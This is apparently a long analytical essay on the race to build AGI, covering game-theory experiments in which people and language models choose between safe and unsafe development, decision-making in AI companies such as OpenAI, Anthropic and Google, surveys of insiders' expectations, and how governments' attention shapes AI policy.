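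When the simulated players respond strongly to earnings, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy that opens with Unsafe and then copies its rival dominates at 60%, and Conditionally Safe dominates at 90%. Conditionally Safe does well at 90% because it finishes just behind an Unsafe rival and so never faces a setback. It loses half a step in the first round and matches the rival from then on. This earns it 16.6 units on average, the best outcome available against such a rival, compared with 6.8 for playing Unsafe throughout.

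A strategy of always playing Safe never lasts, because a rival can play Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, playing Unsafe once gives the rival a 10% chance of a setback but raises the rival's average earnings from 59 units to about 99.

These strongly responsive players behave very differently from the volunteers. Their predicted rates of Unsafe play at the three levels of risk are 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9%, while the volunteers' rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in which language models played the same game.

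Fernández Domingos and Han got much closer to what people did by making the simulated players respond only weakly to earnings. At the best-fitting setting, a player comparing their own strategy with one that earns 50 units more adopts it 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model then reproduces the main pattern, with more Unsafe play at 10% risk and little difference between 60% and 90%. This is a modest success, since an equal mixture of the four strategies would play Unsafe about half the time at any level of risk. The noise in the model represents the behavior that earnings don't explain, which was most of the behavior in this experiment.

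### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include both of the original experimenters, had seven language models play the two-player race. People had played Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The rates for the models were 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

Each AI model's play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game in the analysis fit one of two. Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Under the earnings table, that is close to the best strategy for a player who expects a Safe rival to stay Safe. Opus 5 also responded to risk much more sharply than people did.

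The AI models also reacted to different things. Pham and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The most important factor for people and Claude Sonnet 5 was the rival's last move (48% and 51% of the predictive weight). For GPT-5-nano it was the model's own position in the race (44%), and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk (35% and 40%). However, the predictions for people were right only 54% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, so even the rival's last move did little to predict what people chose.

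AI models played Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when their instructions gave them the personality of a risk-taking company executive instead of a very cautious one. People's attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambles, had made almost no difference to how they played.

It is also unclear whether all of the AI models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected earnings. Its play also changed when they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Larger models may well do better, but researchers should run such checks before substituting any language model for people in race experiments. The human volunteers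 also saw the words "Safe" and "Unsafe", and Fernández Domingos and Han did not test how people would play with neutral labels.

### Races where effort costs money

Economists ran race experiments long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a well-known theory of patent races, in which firms pay for research in several stages and the first to finish wins. The theory predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower and that the race will become a near-monopoly as the gap between them grows, but neither happened in the experiment. Leaders invested no more than followers who were reasonably close, and investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted.

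More recent results fit the theory better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had people play ten races each, choosing in every round between no research, a little and a lot. Players did the most research when they were level, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. Play also moved closer to the predicted equilibrium in the second half of each session, once people had some practice. The volunteers in the AI race played it only once. That may resemble the real race to build AGI, which nobody will have practised, but it makes it hard to tell whether the volunteers' choices reflected settled preferences or confusion.

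Followers give up in a patent race but take more risks in an AI race, probably partly because the payments differ. Research costs money in Kassab and Xie's experiment, so a player who expects to lose can save by stopping. In the AI race, Unsafe development costs a losing player nothing. A real AI company that falls behind has both incentives, since it can save on computing power by giving up or save time by cutting back on safety tests. These experiments don't show which it would choose, and its choice may depend on whether investors are willing to keep funding it.

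Kassab and Xie describe two other patent-race experiments. Silipo (2005) let players choose between cooperating on research and working independently. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. If AI companies behaved similarly, an agreement to slow down would be most likely to break down when AGI seemed close, which is also when it would matter most. Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) found that people responded less to changes in the rules of the race than players who calculated perfectly would. A model in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more, fitted their behaviour better. The volunteers who played much the same way at 60% and 90% may be another example of people responding weakly to a change in the rules.

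### Officials and experts at the table

Simulation games bring in people who, unlike most of these volunteers, might one day advise a president or run an AI company. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that began in 2018, teams play governments and AI developers, all trying to build radically transformative AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

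RAND runs shorter exercises about crises involving AGI. Girven, a member of the team, reported in 2025 that it had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which players recommend a response to a crisis while acting as the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security.

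In one of the scenarios, which deals with rivalry over AGI, players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. This matches the formal models, where a larger prize for winning makes a race more intense. But the players brought these beliefs with them, and people who were already hawkish may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

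The results of a game also depend heavily on its design. In Paris, the players decided to block chip exports, but it was the moderator who linked that decision to an invasion. A moderator who thought that an export ban would make China more cautious could have announced that it did, and the players would have learned a different lesson. If all the players are advising Washington, the scenario determines what Beijing does. They can learn that Beijing would have accepted an offer only if the designers have already decided that it would. If a new crisis arrives every half hour, any group of players will make hurried decisions.

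These games are therefore better evidence about how officials reason than about how a race would end. They can reveal options nobody had considered, or show that two departments each expect the other to act. To learn about outcomes, organisers would have to run the same game many times and randomly vary one assumption. For example, they could tell a random half of the groups that being first brings a permanent advantage, and the other half that rivals usually catch up within a year.

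### What carries over to AI developers

People respond to what their rivals have just done, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI companies. It agrees with a large body of research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which strategies that copy the other player's last move are among the most common. It suggests that one developer's visible shortcut could spread to others, and perhaps that visible caution could too. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because the two estimates from Fernández Domingos and Han's own data differ by a factor of two, and the volunteers saw each of their rival's moves immediately and exactly, which AI companies do not.

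It is less clear that people ignore the size of the danger. Volunteers with £2 at stake have little reason to work out how 60% differs from 90%. A company with billions at stake can pay someone to work this out, but will not have an exact probability to start from.

In the experiment, a setback affected only the winner who suffered it, whereas a disaster caused by AGI could affect everyone. This is the biggest difference from real AI development, and it changes the best strategy as well as the moral question. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player could earn 16.6 units by staying just behind an Unsafe rival, because losers faced no risk. If the rival's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, that figure would fall to about 1.7. Playing Unsafe throughout would still earn 6.8 if a single draw decided the fate of both players, so it would become the better response. The experiment may therefore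 understate how hard restraint is when the danger is shared, unless people are more careful with other people's earnings than with their own.

The volunteers also had no way to stop the race, talk to each other or make an agreement, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether companies would keep to a joint pause.

A stronger experiment would register the effects of the rival's last move and of falling behind as its main hypotheses. It would assign starting positions at random, much as Kassab and Xie varied them. To isolate the effect of the rival's move, it could ask players in advance what they would do after each possible move, then carry out the answer that applied. It would also need more people. Given how much the volunteers varied, it would need about 350 in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, and more after accounting for paired players' influence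 on each other.

Some groups should face a shared disaster, and some should know only that the risk is between, say, 10% and 90%. Others should be able to stop racing, with a delay before their rival finds out, to test Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that slow detection can keep a race going. Some players should be executives and officials, deciding in teams as they do at work, while online volunteers play the same game. If the volunteers behaved like the professionals, researchers could rely on volunteers for most later experiments.

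## Bounded rationality inside AI companies

AI companies fall somewhere between the players in the race models, who are assumed to calculate perfectly, and the volunteers in the experiments, who clearly did not. A company can pay people to work out what the volunteers had to guess, but those people work to deadlines, answer to managers and have more to read than they have time for.

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who helped found AI research, developed a theory of how people with limited knowledge make decisions. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing "economic man", who knows his options and can compute the best one, with someone who has only the information and computing ability of a real person. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon explained that rationality is bounded when it falls short of omniscience.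 People do not know all their options, are unsure about outside events, and cannot work out every consequence.

One way to cope is satisficing, or taking the first option that meets a set standard. Simon's example is someone selling a house who would accept $15,000. Suppose she gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be any amount between $10,000 and $20,000, and must accept the third if she refuses the first two. A seller who calculated perfectly would work backwards. The third offer averages $15,000, so she should refuse anything lower on the second day. That makes reaching the second day worth $16,250, so she should refuse anything lower than that on the first. On average she gets $16,953. A satisficer who takes the first offer above $15,000 averages $16,875, only $78 less. Even with a badly chosen standard of $18,000, she would average $16,440.

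People's standards rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not. Simon's seller, for example, starts with a high minimum price and adjusts it after seeing the offers.

### How companies decide

In the 1930s Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but argued constantly about money. One saw a playground as a green space to maintain, and the other as a place for adults to supervise children's play. Nobody could measure how much good another dollar would do on either side, so each man pursued a smaller goal that he could observe. An AI company can have the same problem. Nobody there can measure day to day whether they are making AGI go well, but a safety researcher can count failed tests and a product manager can count users.

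Richard Cyert and James March, Simon's colleagues at Carnegie, extended the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of groups that bargain with each other. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, notes that such decision-makers may have several goals that can't be measured on a common scale. Cyert and March's firms rarely resolve the conflicts between goals. They attend to one goal at a time and follow routines instead of trying to predict the future. They look for new solutions only when something goes wrong, and they start close to the problem and to what they already do. They also adjust their targets based on past results. If a developer like this found that its model failed a safety test, it would train the model to pass that test before asking whether to build the model at all.

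In November 2023, coalition bargaining at OpenAI led to a result that nobody would have predicted from the company's governing documents alone. The board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within a week.

### What bounded rationality is not

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they build tools to monitor it instead. If they miss a warning in the part they never read, that is bounded rationality, because the company has the information but not enough attention to process it.

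Plain ignorance is different from bounded rationality. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, hardly anyone knew how much better large language models do at mathematical problems when they write out their steps. Somebody had to try it to find out, because reading the existing test results more carefully would not have revealed it.

Incentives can lead a company to make bad decisions even when it has the information it needs and the time to use it. Martin points out in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for slower development, and AI stocks fell that week. A chief executive who sincerely wanted to slow down would still have had a strong financial reason not to.

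Irrationality means acting against one's own goals as one understands them. An AI company would be irrational if its leaders knew a fault would harm them more than a delay, had the repair ready, and launched without it because a rival's announcement had made them angry. Some economists use the word more broadly. Simon noted that Gary Becker called any departure from maximisation irrational, so the house seller who lost $78 would count as irrational under Becker's usage.

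Asking what would change a decision helps distinguish bounded rationality from ignorance, incentives and irrationality. Extra time and staff help with bounded rationality, and new research helps with ignorance. Neither does much about incentives, which call for liability or an agreement with rivals. People who make an irrational decision can see that it was wrong once they have calmed down.

### Deadlines, hopes and small breaches

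A developer that satisfices on safety runs tests until the model looks good enough, and that standard depends on the launch date. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI, which had waited about six months to launch GPT-4, had squeezed the main safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into a single week. One employee told the paper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. Shorter testing does not prove that standards have fallen, since tests can become faster and a similar model may need fewer of them. It would be better evidence if users found more serious faults after launch as testing time fell. Developers also do not always go ahead with a planned launch, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

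The house seller is right to lower her standard as her deadline approaches, because she has to sell. But a company has usually chosen its own deadline, and its model gets no safer as the date approaches.

The planning fallacy makes this worse. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go badly, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

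Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of training and then four weeks of safety tests, with a fixed launch date. If training overruns by 25%, half the testing time is lost, and if it overruns by 50%, none is left. The delay cuts into the final tests because they can't start until the model is finished. The planning fallacy would appear in a developer's records as repeated overruns with no change to the next plan.

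This fallacy concerns people's forecasts of their own work, whereas forecasts of AI in general can be wrong in either direction. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Many later forecasters underestimated progress. Safety would be most at risk if capabilities arrived earlier than expected and safeguards later.

Motivated reasoning is finding good arguments for what one already wants to believe. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the documents from a real lawsuit and asked them to negotiate a settlement. Only 6% of pairs failed to agree when they read the documents before learning which side they were on, compared with 28% when they learned their side first, because each side then interpreted the same evidence in its own favour. Staff who own shares in an AI company already know their side when they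 read evidence about its models. To measure the effect, the company could give its reviewers the same test results and tell a random half that the model was a rival's. If that half judged the model more strictly, that would be motivated reasoning.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On early space shuttle flights, hot gas damaged rubber seals that the designers had expected to stay intact. The shuttle came back safely, so engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. When worse damage appeared, they judged that acceptable too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that the engineers were following the rules. In January 1986, on the shuttle's 25th flight, a seal failed and seven people died. The earlier safe returns were only weak evidence of safety, because a fault that destroys one flight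 in 25 on average has a 38% chance of destroying none of the first 24.

An AI developer would show the same pattern if it skipped a required check, saw no harm and then treated the check as optional. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described a possible case to *The New York Times*. He said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing that used GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 but later confirmed that it had. One breach is not enough to establish normalisation. An investigator would also need to find later decisions that cited the breach or copied it.

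### "Better us than them"

Many people who fear AGI work on it because they think somebody worse would otherwise build it first. Their argument has three premises: someone will build AGI anyway, they would build it more safely themselves, and their joining in will not make the others hurry. The conclusion is both flattering and profitable for them, which is when motivated reasoning is hardest to rule out.

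Suppose a company is deciding whether to join the race to build AGI. If it stays out, others will certainly build AGI, with a 20% risk of disaster. The company's own AGI would carry a 10% risk, and it has a one in four chance of finishing first. If it joins, the overall risk falls to 17.5%. That gain disappears if its entry makes everyone hurry and raises every developer's risk by a seventh. Even if nobody hurries, the gain disappears if there was only an 87.5% chance of anyone building AGI without the company and its entry makes AGI certain.

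Altman put the first premise to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email that later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Eleven years later, Martin still saw a "collective fatalism" in the industry. History mostly supports the premise. Google had bought DeepMind, which was already pursuing AGI, in 2014, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But when AGI arrives also matters, because if OpenAI's absence had delayed it by five years, safety researchers would have had five more years to work.

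OpenAI's staff disagreed about the second premise. Seven of them left and founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports former employees' accounts that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive. People who knew OpenAI well had therefore rejected its claim to be the safer builder, and they then made the same claim about their own company. In 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

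Anthropic now faces similar criticism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety. Anthropic replies that it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful development can succeed commercially and so makes companies compete on safety. It had a safety team before it had a product, which is good evidence of its founders' intentions. But the premise is about how the company will behave when AGI is close, and by then the founders will be a tiny part of a workforce that already exceeds 5,000. The testimony of people who resign in protest doesn't settle the matter either, because they are not a representative sample.

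The third premise looks weakest. The court-released emails show OpenAI and DeepMind reacting to each other from the start. In December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It released Claude in 2023, once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. A year later it announced a model that beat GPT-4 on most common tests.

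OpenAI has a different defence, which accepts some acceleration. Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that starting sooner could make later progress more gradual, because there would be fewer unused chips available to amplify a sudden breakthrough. Gradual progress would give society time to adapt. This argument requires the supply of chips not to grow much in response, but ChatGPT's success set off an enormous expansion in that supply.

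### Google's hurry in 2022–23

The release of ChatGPT is also the best historical test of whether one company's move speeds up another. Google had kept its own chatbot technology, LaMDA, from the general public, partly because it might give false or offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" within three weeks. In January the newspaper described Google's plans for more than 20 new AI products and a "green lane" to speed up their ethics reviews.

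Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake about a space telescope, and on 8 February Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value. Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of the team assessing its risks had overruled colleagues who thought it was not ready. Google said she had taken the question to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

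Incentives explain much of this. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, so Google had more to lose by waiting, and a perfectly rational company might also have accepted more risk. The advertisement is harder to explain by incentives, because its mistake hurt Google itself and anyone could have caught it with a quick search. It looks like people in a hurry checked less than their own interests required. The episode also fits Cyert and March's account, in which a firm starts looking for solutions when a problem appears and begins with what it already has, as Google did when it built Bard on a version of LaMDA, its existing model.

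OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview and did not expect the response it got. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, told The Verge in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

### Do insiders know more?

People inside AI companies expect much faster progress than people outside. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its staff and to American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the responding staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

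*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park Junghwan, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives details that affect the comparison. The staff sample was 1,334 people, and Anthropic did not weight their answers to represent the whole company. The 10,980 members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did so, depending on the question, but the researchers excluded those answers. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. These differences probably change the size of the gap, but they could hardly create one this large.

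Insiders may have seen more of what AI does in practice. They work alongside large numbers of AI agents every day, and 59% of them said that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and they drew the same connection between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories of the labour market.

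Anthropic may instead attract and keep people who already believe in rapid progress. According to Nolan, most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Amodei addresses the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which have produced a shared "constellation of beliefs", in the words of a *Washington Post* article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Staff who own shares also have a financial reason to expect rapid progress.

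Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. If Anthropic hired from the general public, 39% of whom held the belief, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as non-believers to join and stay. But Anthropic hires from a narrower group, and if 70% of the engineers and researchers it might hire already held the belief, believers would have to be only about four times as likely. Outside experts are therefore a better comparison group than the public. The Pew Research Center's research director, Eileen Yam, told podcast host Wiblin that Pew has also found a large gap between AI experts and the public. That gap is more about whether AI will be good for people than about how fast it will advance.

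Anthropic could better understand why its staff hold this belief by asking applicants the same question before they start, including those who turn the job down, and asking recruits again every few months. If 91% of recruits held the belief on arrival, selection would be the main cause. If 70% did and the figure later rose, something at the company would be changing their minds. The company's growth makes this easy to study because many staff are new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been there for only about nine months. Anthropic could already split the survey by length of service, but without early answers from people who have since left, it couldn't tell whether staff had changed their minds or those with certain views had left. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning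 the race is dangerous* (2026) describes worried staff as choosing between "exit" and "voice", and those who exit disappear from the next survey. Coxon's departure, for instance, removed someone who expected fast progress and feared it.

Recruits could change their minds after joining because of evidence or because of listening to Amodei, so their forecasts also need checking against events. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, employees estimate how much of their work involved AI 12 months earlier. If they also predicted the figure for 12 months ahead, those forecasts could be checked, but employees could influence the result by using Claude more. In a fairer test, staff, outside AI researchers and heavy users of AI elsewhere would forecast the same results at other companies, using the same public information. If staff were more accurate than the others only when they could also use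 what they had seen at work, their advantage would come from knowing something the others did not. If they were more accurate using public information alone, Anthropic might have selected people for a belief that happened to be right. Neither result would show that staff are equally good at judging the danger of their own models, where they have more reason to fool themselves.

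## How governments decide with little attention to spare

An AI company can put almost all its staff to work on AI. A government must also handle wars, budgets and hospitals, and only a few people at the top can settle a hard question. In September 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was leading America's AI talks with China. The same meetings had to cover trade and rare earths, as Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026).

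Expertise is scarce too. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. The talks achieved little, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion among China specialists.

Companies can change their plans at any time, whereas governments often wait for an election, a summit or a disaster. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, while AI went from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' code in only four years.

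### Long stillness and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how governments behave under these limits. Most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium, borrowing the term from palaeontology.

Their explanation builds on Simon's idea of bounded rationality. A government handles hundreds of issues, but its leaders can look closely at only a few at a time. They leave the rest to small groups of specialists, who tend to share a view of the problem and make small adjustments. When outsiders start looking at an issue, they raise new concerns that attract more outsiders, and the old policy can collapse quickly. In the 1950s, a small circle of officials, legislators and companies ran American nuclear power and presented it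 as clean progress. Critics later raised doubts about safety, and courts and other committees of Congress got involved. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, though rising costs also played a part.

Jones and Baumgartner later looked for the same pattern in federal spending. If a government responded in proportion to a steady flow of small pieces of news, yearly changes in its budgets would roughly follow a bell curve. Actual budgets have more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve predicts, and fewer in between. Limited attention would produce this pattern, but so would a constitution that lets many people block a decision, or problems that arrive in bursts.

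John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) uses 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to study when policy changes. He found that a "policy window" opens when people notice a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the political mood is favourable. The proposal often comes first, and its supporters wait for a problem to attach it to. Windows soon close, so a proposal that isn't ready usually misses its chance.

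Some opportunities to make policy come on a schedule. In 2026, US-China cooperation on AI advanced from one presidential summit to the next. In May the two governments discussed guardrails in Beijing, and in September their leaders agreed at the White House to set up an alert system. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent set out plans for the next meeting, in Shenzhen, which was to advance a dialogue on "superintelligence". The speech also covered tariffs, farm purchases and investment.

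### What officials do with evidence

Researchers have run experiments on how officials and politicians use evidence once they do pay attention. None of these experiments concerned AGI.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed people at workshops on evaluating aid programmes. Of 526 eligible attendees, 162 took part, including government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. The experiment also included staff at the headquarters of two development banks. Participants estimated how likely a programme was to have various effects, saw study results, and then gave new estimates. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the results and their precision.

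Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 percentage points, and a study then finds a rise of 5. If the study is as precise as her own estimate, she should raise her estimate halfway, to 4. If the study's variance is four times as large, she should raise it only a fifth of the way, to 3.4. The participants distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results. They also adjusted their estimates more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. These two habits could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, and to give a range of likely effects that was 31% too narrow.

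The officials were no more biased than the researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain despite knowing less about the programmes. People paid more attention to precision when shown sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. If ministers pay similarly little attention to the range in an AI timeline, a forecast of 2030 give or take two years will have much the same effect on them as one of 2030 give or take twenty.

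*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department for political bias. A fifth of them were asked to judge a skin cream from a small table of results, and the rest saw the same numbers presented as a study of the minimum wage. The numbers came from an earlier American experiment. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, but someone who noticed only the 223 could easily conclude that the cream works.

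*Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals*, a summary by the IGC, an economics research centre, reports that staff read data about a skin cream well but read data about the minimum wage much less accurately. The minimum-wage question was longer and more complicated, which may explain some of the errors. But Banuri and colleagues also found that people's answers leaned towards their own views on inequality, which the question's difficulty can't explain. Discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of the biases the researchers tested.

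*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), by Lior Sheffer and colleagues, tested more than 300 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them no better than ordinary citizens at avoiding common errors in decision-making. The politicians were more likely than the public to keep funding a failing project because money had already been spent on it, and to favor a policy because it was presented as the existing one. The wording of a choice also strongly affected them. In the standard test of this, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer to save 200 for certain when the options are described as lives saved, but prefer to gamble on saving everyone when the same options are described as deaths. If this carries over to AI, politicians will accept more risk when they think of a slowdown as losing their country's lead.

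Evidence can still change what governments do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with leaders from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, who were willing to pay for research findings and changed their beliefs after seeing them. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the letters were cheap, and other governments had already tried them. Ministers deciding whether to regulate AGI have no trial results to draw on.

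### Did the evidence change, or only the attention?

If attention drives AI policy, policy should change suddenly when more people pay attention to AI, even if the evidence has barely changed, and gradually return to where it was when their attention moves elsewhere.

Britain's behaviour in 2023 fits this fairly well. On 29 March the government published a plan for AI regulation that was mainly about encouraging innovation. On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first global summit on AI safety. A new leap in capabilities doesn't explain the change, because GPT-4 had come out two weeks before the plan. But during that spring, well-known researchers had called for a six-month pause, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from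 AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Most of the arguments were years old, but the experts' worry was partly new evidence for ministers who couldn't judge the arguments themselves. Officials may also have written most of the March plan before they saw GPT-4. In November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed an agreement at Bletchley Park. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) calls it the world's first international agreement on AI safety.

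By the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the mood had changed. The summit had dropped "safety" from its name. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Yet an international scientific report that grew out of the Bletchley summit, published less than two weeks before the Paris one, had described growing evidence that AI could help with hacking and biological attacks.

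Elections explain the turn more simply than the shift in attention does, at least in America. The Republicans had promised in July 2024 to repeal President Biden's order on AI safety, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office. Britain also had a new government, whose first priority was economic growth.

The turn had begun before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, though many people credit DeepSeek with it. Britain had published its plan to expand AI a week earlier. R1 did provide new evidence that China was closer to the United States than many American officials had assumed, since it performed about as well as OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several tests. But the figure that caused the most alarm, a cost of under $6 million for a final training run, came from a paper DeepSeek had published in December about an earlier model. Few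 people outside the field noticed until 27 January, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". Texas banned the company's app from state devices four days later, and Australia soon banned it from federal ones.

Attention triggered those bans and strengthened the broader turn, but it did not determine the direction of policy. Some people took DeepSeek as proof that export controls on chips had failed, and others as proof that America should tighten them. Kingdon would have expected both groups to use the new problem to promote policies they already favoured.

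A better test of whether evidence matters came in 2026, because the same American administration was in office before and after the evidence changed. In 2025 it had appeared to oppose restrictions on frontier developers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to computer security to release publicly. According to ChinaFile, officials then began to say that some regulation might be wise, and Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government checks for 30 days before a model's release. Researchers had warned for years that AI would learn to find and exploit software flaws, but a working example moved officials more than the forecasts had. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in Anthropic, also says that most policymakers were hard to convince while the dangers were still only predictions. Governments that wait for a clear example will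 act too late if the first one is a catastrophe.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

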